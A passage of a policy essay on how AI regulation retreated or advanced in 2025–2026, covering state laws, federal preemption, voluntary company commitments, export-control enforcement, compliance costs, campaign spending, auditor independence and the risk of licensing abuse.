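The law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him as saying he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time. Mondaq links Colorado's change to wider worries about overregulation, which also contributed to the European delay. EU negotiators reached their deal only a week before Polis signed, so it is more likely that both governments gave way to similar pressure than that one copied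 the other.

### The federal campaign against state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of its main attempts was a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy that would treat a state law like Colorado's as invalid wherever it conflicted with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority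 to override state AI laws.

White House pressure may have stopped a state AI bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

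Other states resisted the pressure, including Connecticut, whose governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

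The FRONTIER Act's ban on further state rules for developers may also become narrower. Representative Lori Trahan's November 19 outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

### Promises without a regulator

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 resembles the example of the two banks. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The narrower promise therefore applies mainly when the company has a big lead and would lose little by pausing. Companies do sometimes stop on their own, but OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed an attack that had embarrassed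 it.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the companies signed together, none has to worry about accepting these burdens alone. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face bad publicity but no legal penalty. The accord would be more likely to hold if the auditors published their findings, because each company could then see whether its rivals were complying.

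### Rules that nobody enforces

Non-enforcement is the hardest form of retreat to detect because the text of the law stays the same. US export controls on AI chips may be an example. Lau and colleagues summarize a New York Times investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents spent months examining it for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after weeks of press coverage, the department added Megaspeed to its list of companies subject to export restrictions.

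### Limits that advanced

Some limits grew stronger over the same period. The law that delayed Europe's high-risk duties also banned, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier developers, and 43 American cities voted to restrict data centers.

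The rules that were rolled back would have imposed costs on thousands of employers, lenders and software companies. Most of those that advanced apply to a few large developers or forbid practices that few companies want to defend. Limits on data centers are an exception, but the people who vote on those limits live next to the data centers. The pattern suggests that a license for frontier developers would be easier to keep in force than a duty on everyone who uses AI. The evidence is weak, though, because the state frontier laws mainly require disclosure and none has yet stopped a company from releasing a profitable model.

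### Compliance costs and head starts

A limit that survives competition and lobbying can still leave the market to the largest companies. If compliance costs every company $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual revenue and 0.02 percent for one with $10 billion. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, makes a similar argument about what it costs small businesses to follow different rules in each state.

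The best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated.

Legislators can reduce the problem by scaling duties to company size. The EU now allows simpler documentation and lower fines for companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody can yet show that the EU's relief protects competition, because the high-risk duties have not begun. Size is also a poor guide to danger when a small company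 sells software that decides which patients a hospital treats first. Reducing some of that company's paperwork is safer than exempting it from testing.

Europe's exemption for older systems gives established companies a different advantage. A company that sells hiring software before December 2027 may be able to keep selling the same design for years, while a new competitor has to meet every requirement. Ending the exemption on a set date would fix this, and the AI Act already does so for systems that public authorities use. US air pollution law set no such date in the 1970s when it exempted existing power plants from the standards for new ones, and owners kept many old plants running for decades.

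Airline regulation suggests a way to keep a license from becoming a barrier to newcomers. When Congress phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes, it left safety certification with the separate Federal Aviation Administration. New airlines entered the market, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. An AI regulator could likewise judge whether a developer is safe without having the power to decide whether the market needs another developer.

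### Political money on both sides

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

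| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They make Leading the Future look more persuasive than it was, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much. Both networks then became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Sledge's sources think the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society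 more harm than good.

Candidates did not always do what their supporters wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, but he later endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Money is probably more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. A federal bill must pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and in practice it needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. An industry group can therefore stop a bill by keeping a fairly small number of senators on its side.

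Money from supporters of regulation carries its own risk, because a company that helps write a licensing law may prefer requirements that it already meets and its rivals do not. Those requirements may still be sound, but a legislature should ask independent experts whether each one reduces risk.

Disclosing donors appears to have had some effect. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he backed out of a second donation of $25 million. A legislature could go further and forbid license holders to fund campaigns. Federal contractors already face such a ban, and New Jersey applies one to casino companies and their senior staff. But in 2020 a federal appeals court struck down a similar Pennsylvania ban because it was too broad. A rule that covered only companies would also miss most of this money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*,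 by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million themselves.

### Assessors who depend on their clients

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to make auditors less dependent on their clients. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with pollution limits, and the factories polluted less.

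This is strong evidence for having a regulator assign AI assessors and pay them with fees from all developers. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether assignment would work without the rechecks. A second auditor can measure emissions from the same chimney again, but two competent AI assessors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. There are also few qualified AI assessors, and many may hope to work for the companies they examine. A regulator could require a waiting period before they do, but this would make them harder to recruit.

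### Officials who can grant or refuse

Officials who control licenses can use them to punish critics. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the Washington Post's coverage of Watergate, said privately that the company would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Some of his allies soon challenged its licenses in Florida. The Post kept them, but it had to pay to defend them and its share price fell.

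They can also use licenses to do favors. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. Two of the buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals don't prove favoritism, since the administration may have thought the sales were good policy.

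The public learned these details in November, when the chair of a House committee released the licensing records. A law could require the agency to publish every decision within days, along with its reasons and a list of the officials the applicant contacted. The chip records show how much such disclosure can reveal, but Congress saw the approvals at least six months after the department granted them.

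Fixed deadlines would help a company if an official preferred to ignore its application. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could ask a judge to order a decision. Automatic approval at the deadline would be simpler, but it would be dangerous if the application was for a frontier model that nobody had finished testing.

Companies also need a court that can act quickly. Anthropic won its injunction against the Defense Department within weeks, but it is a rich company that was willing to fight in public. A small developer that needed its license renewed might stop criticizing the government instead, and there would be no court case to show it.
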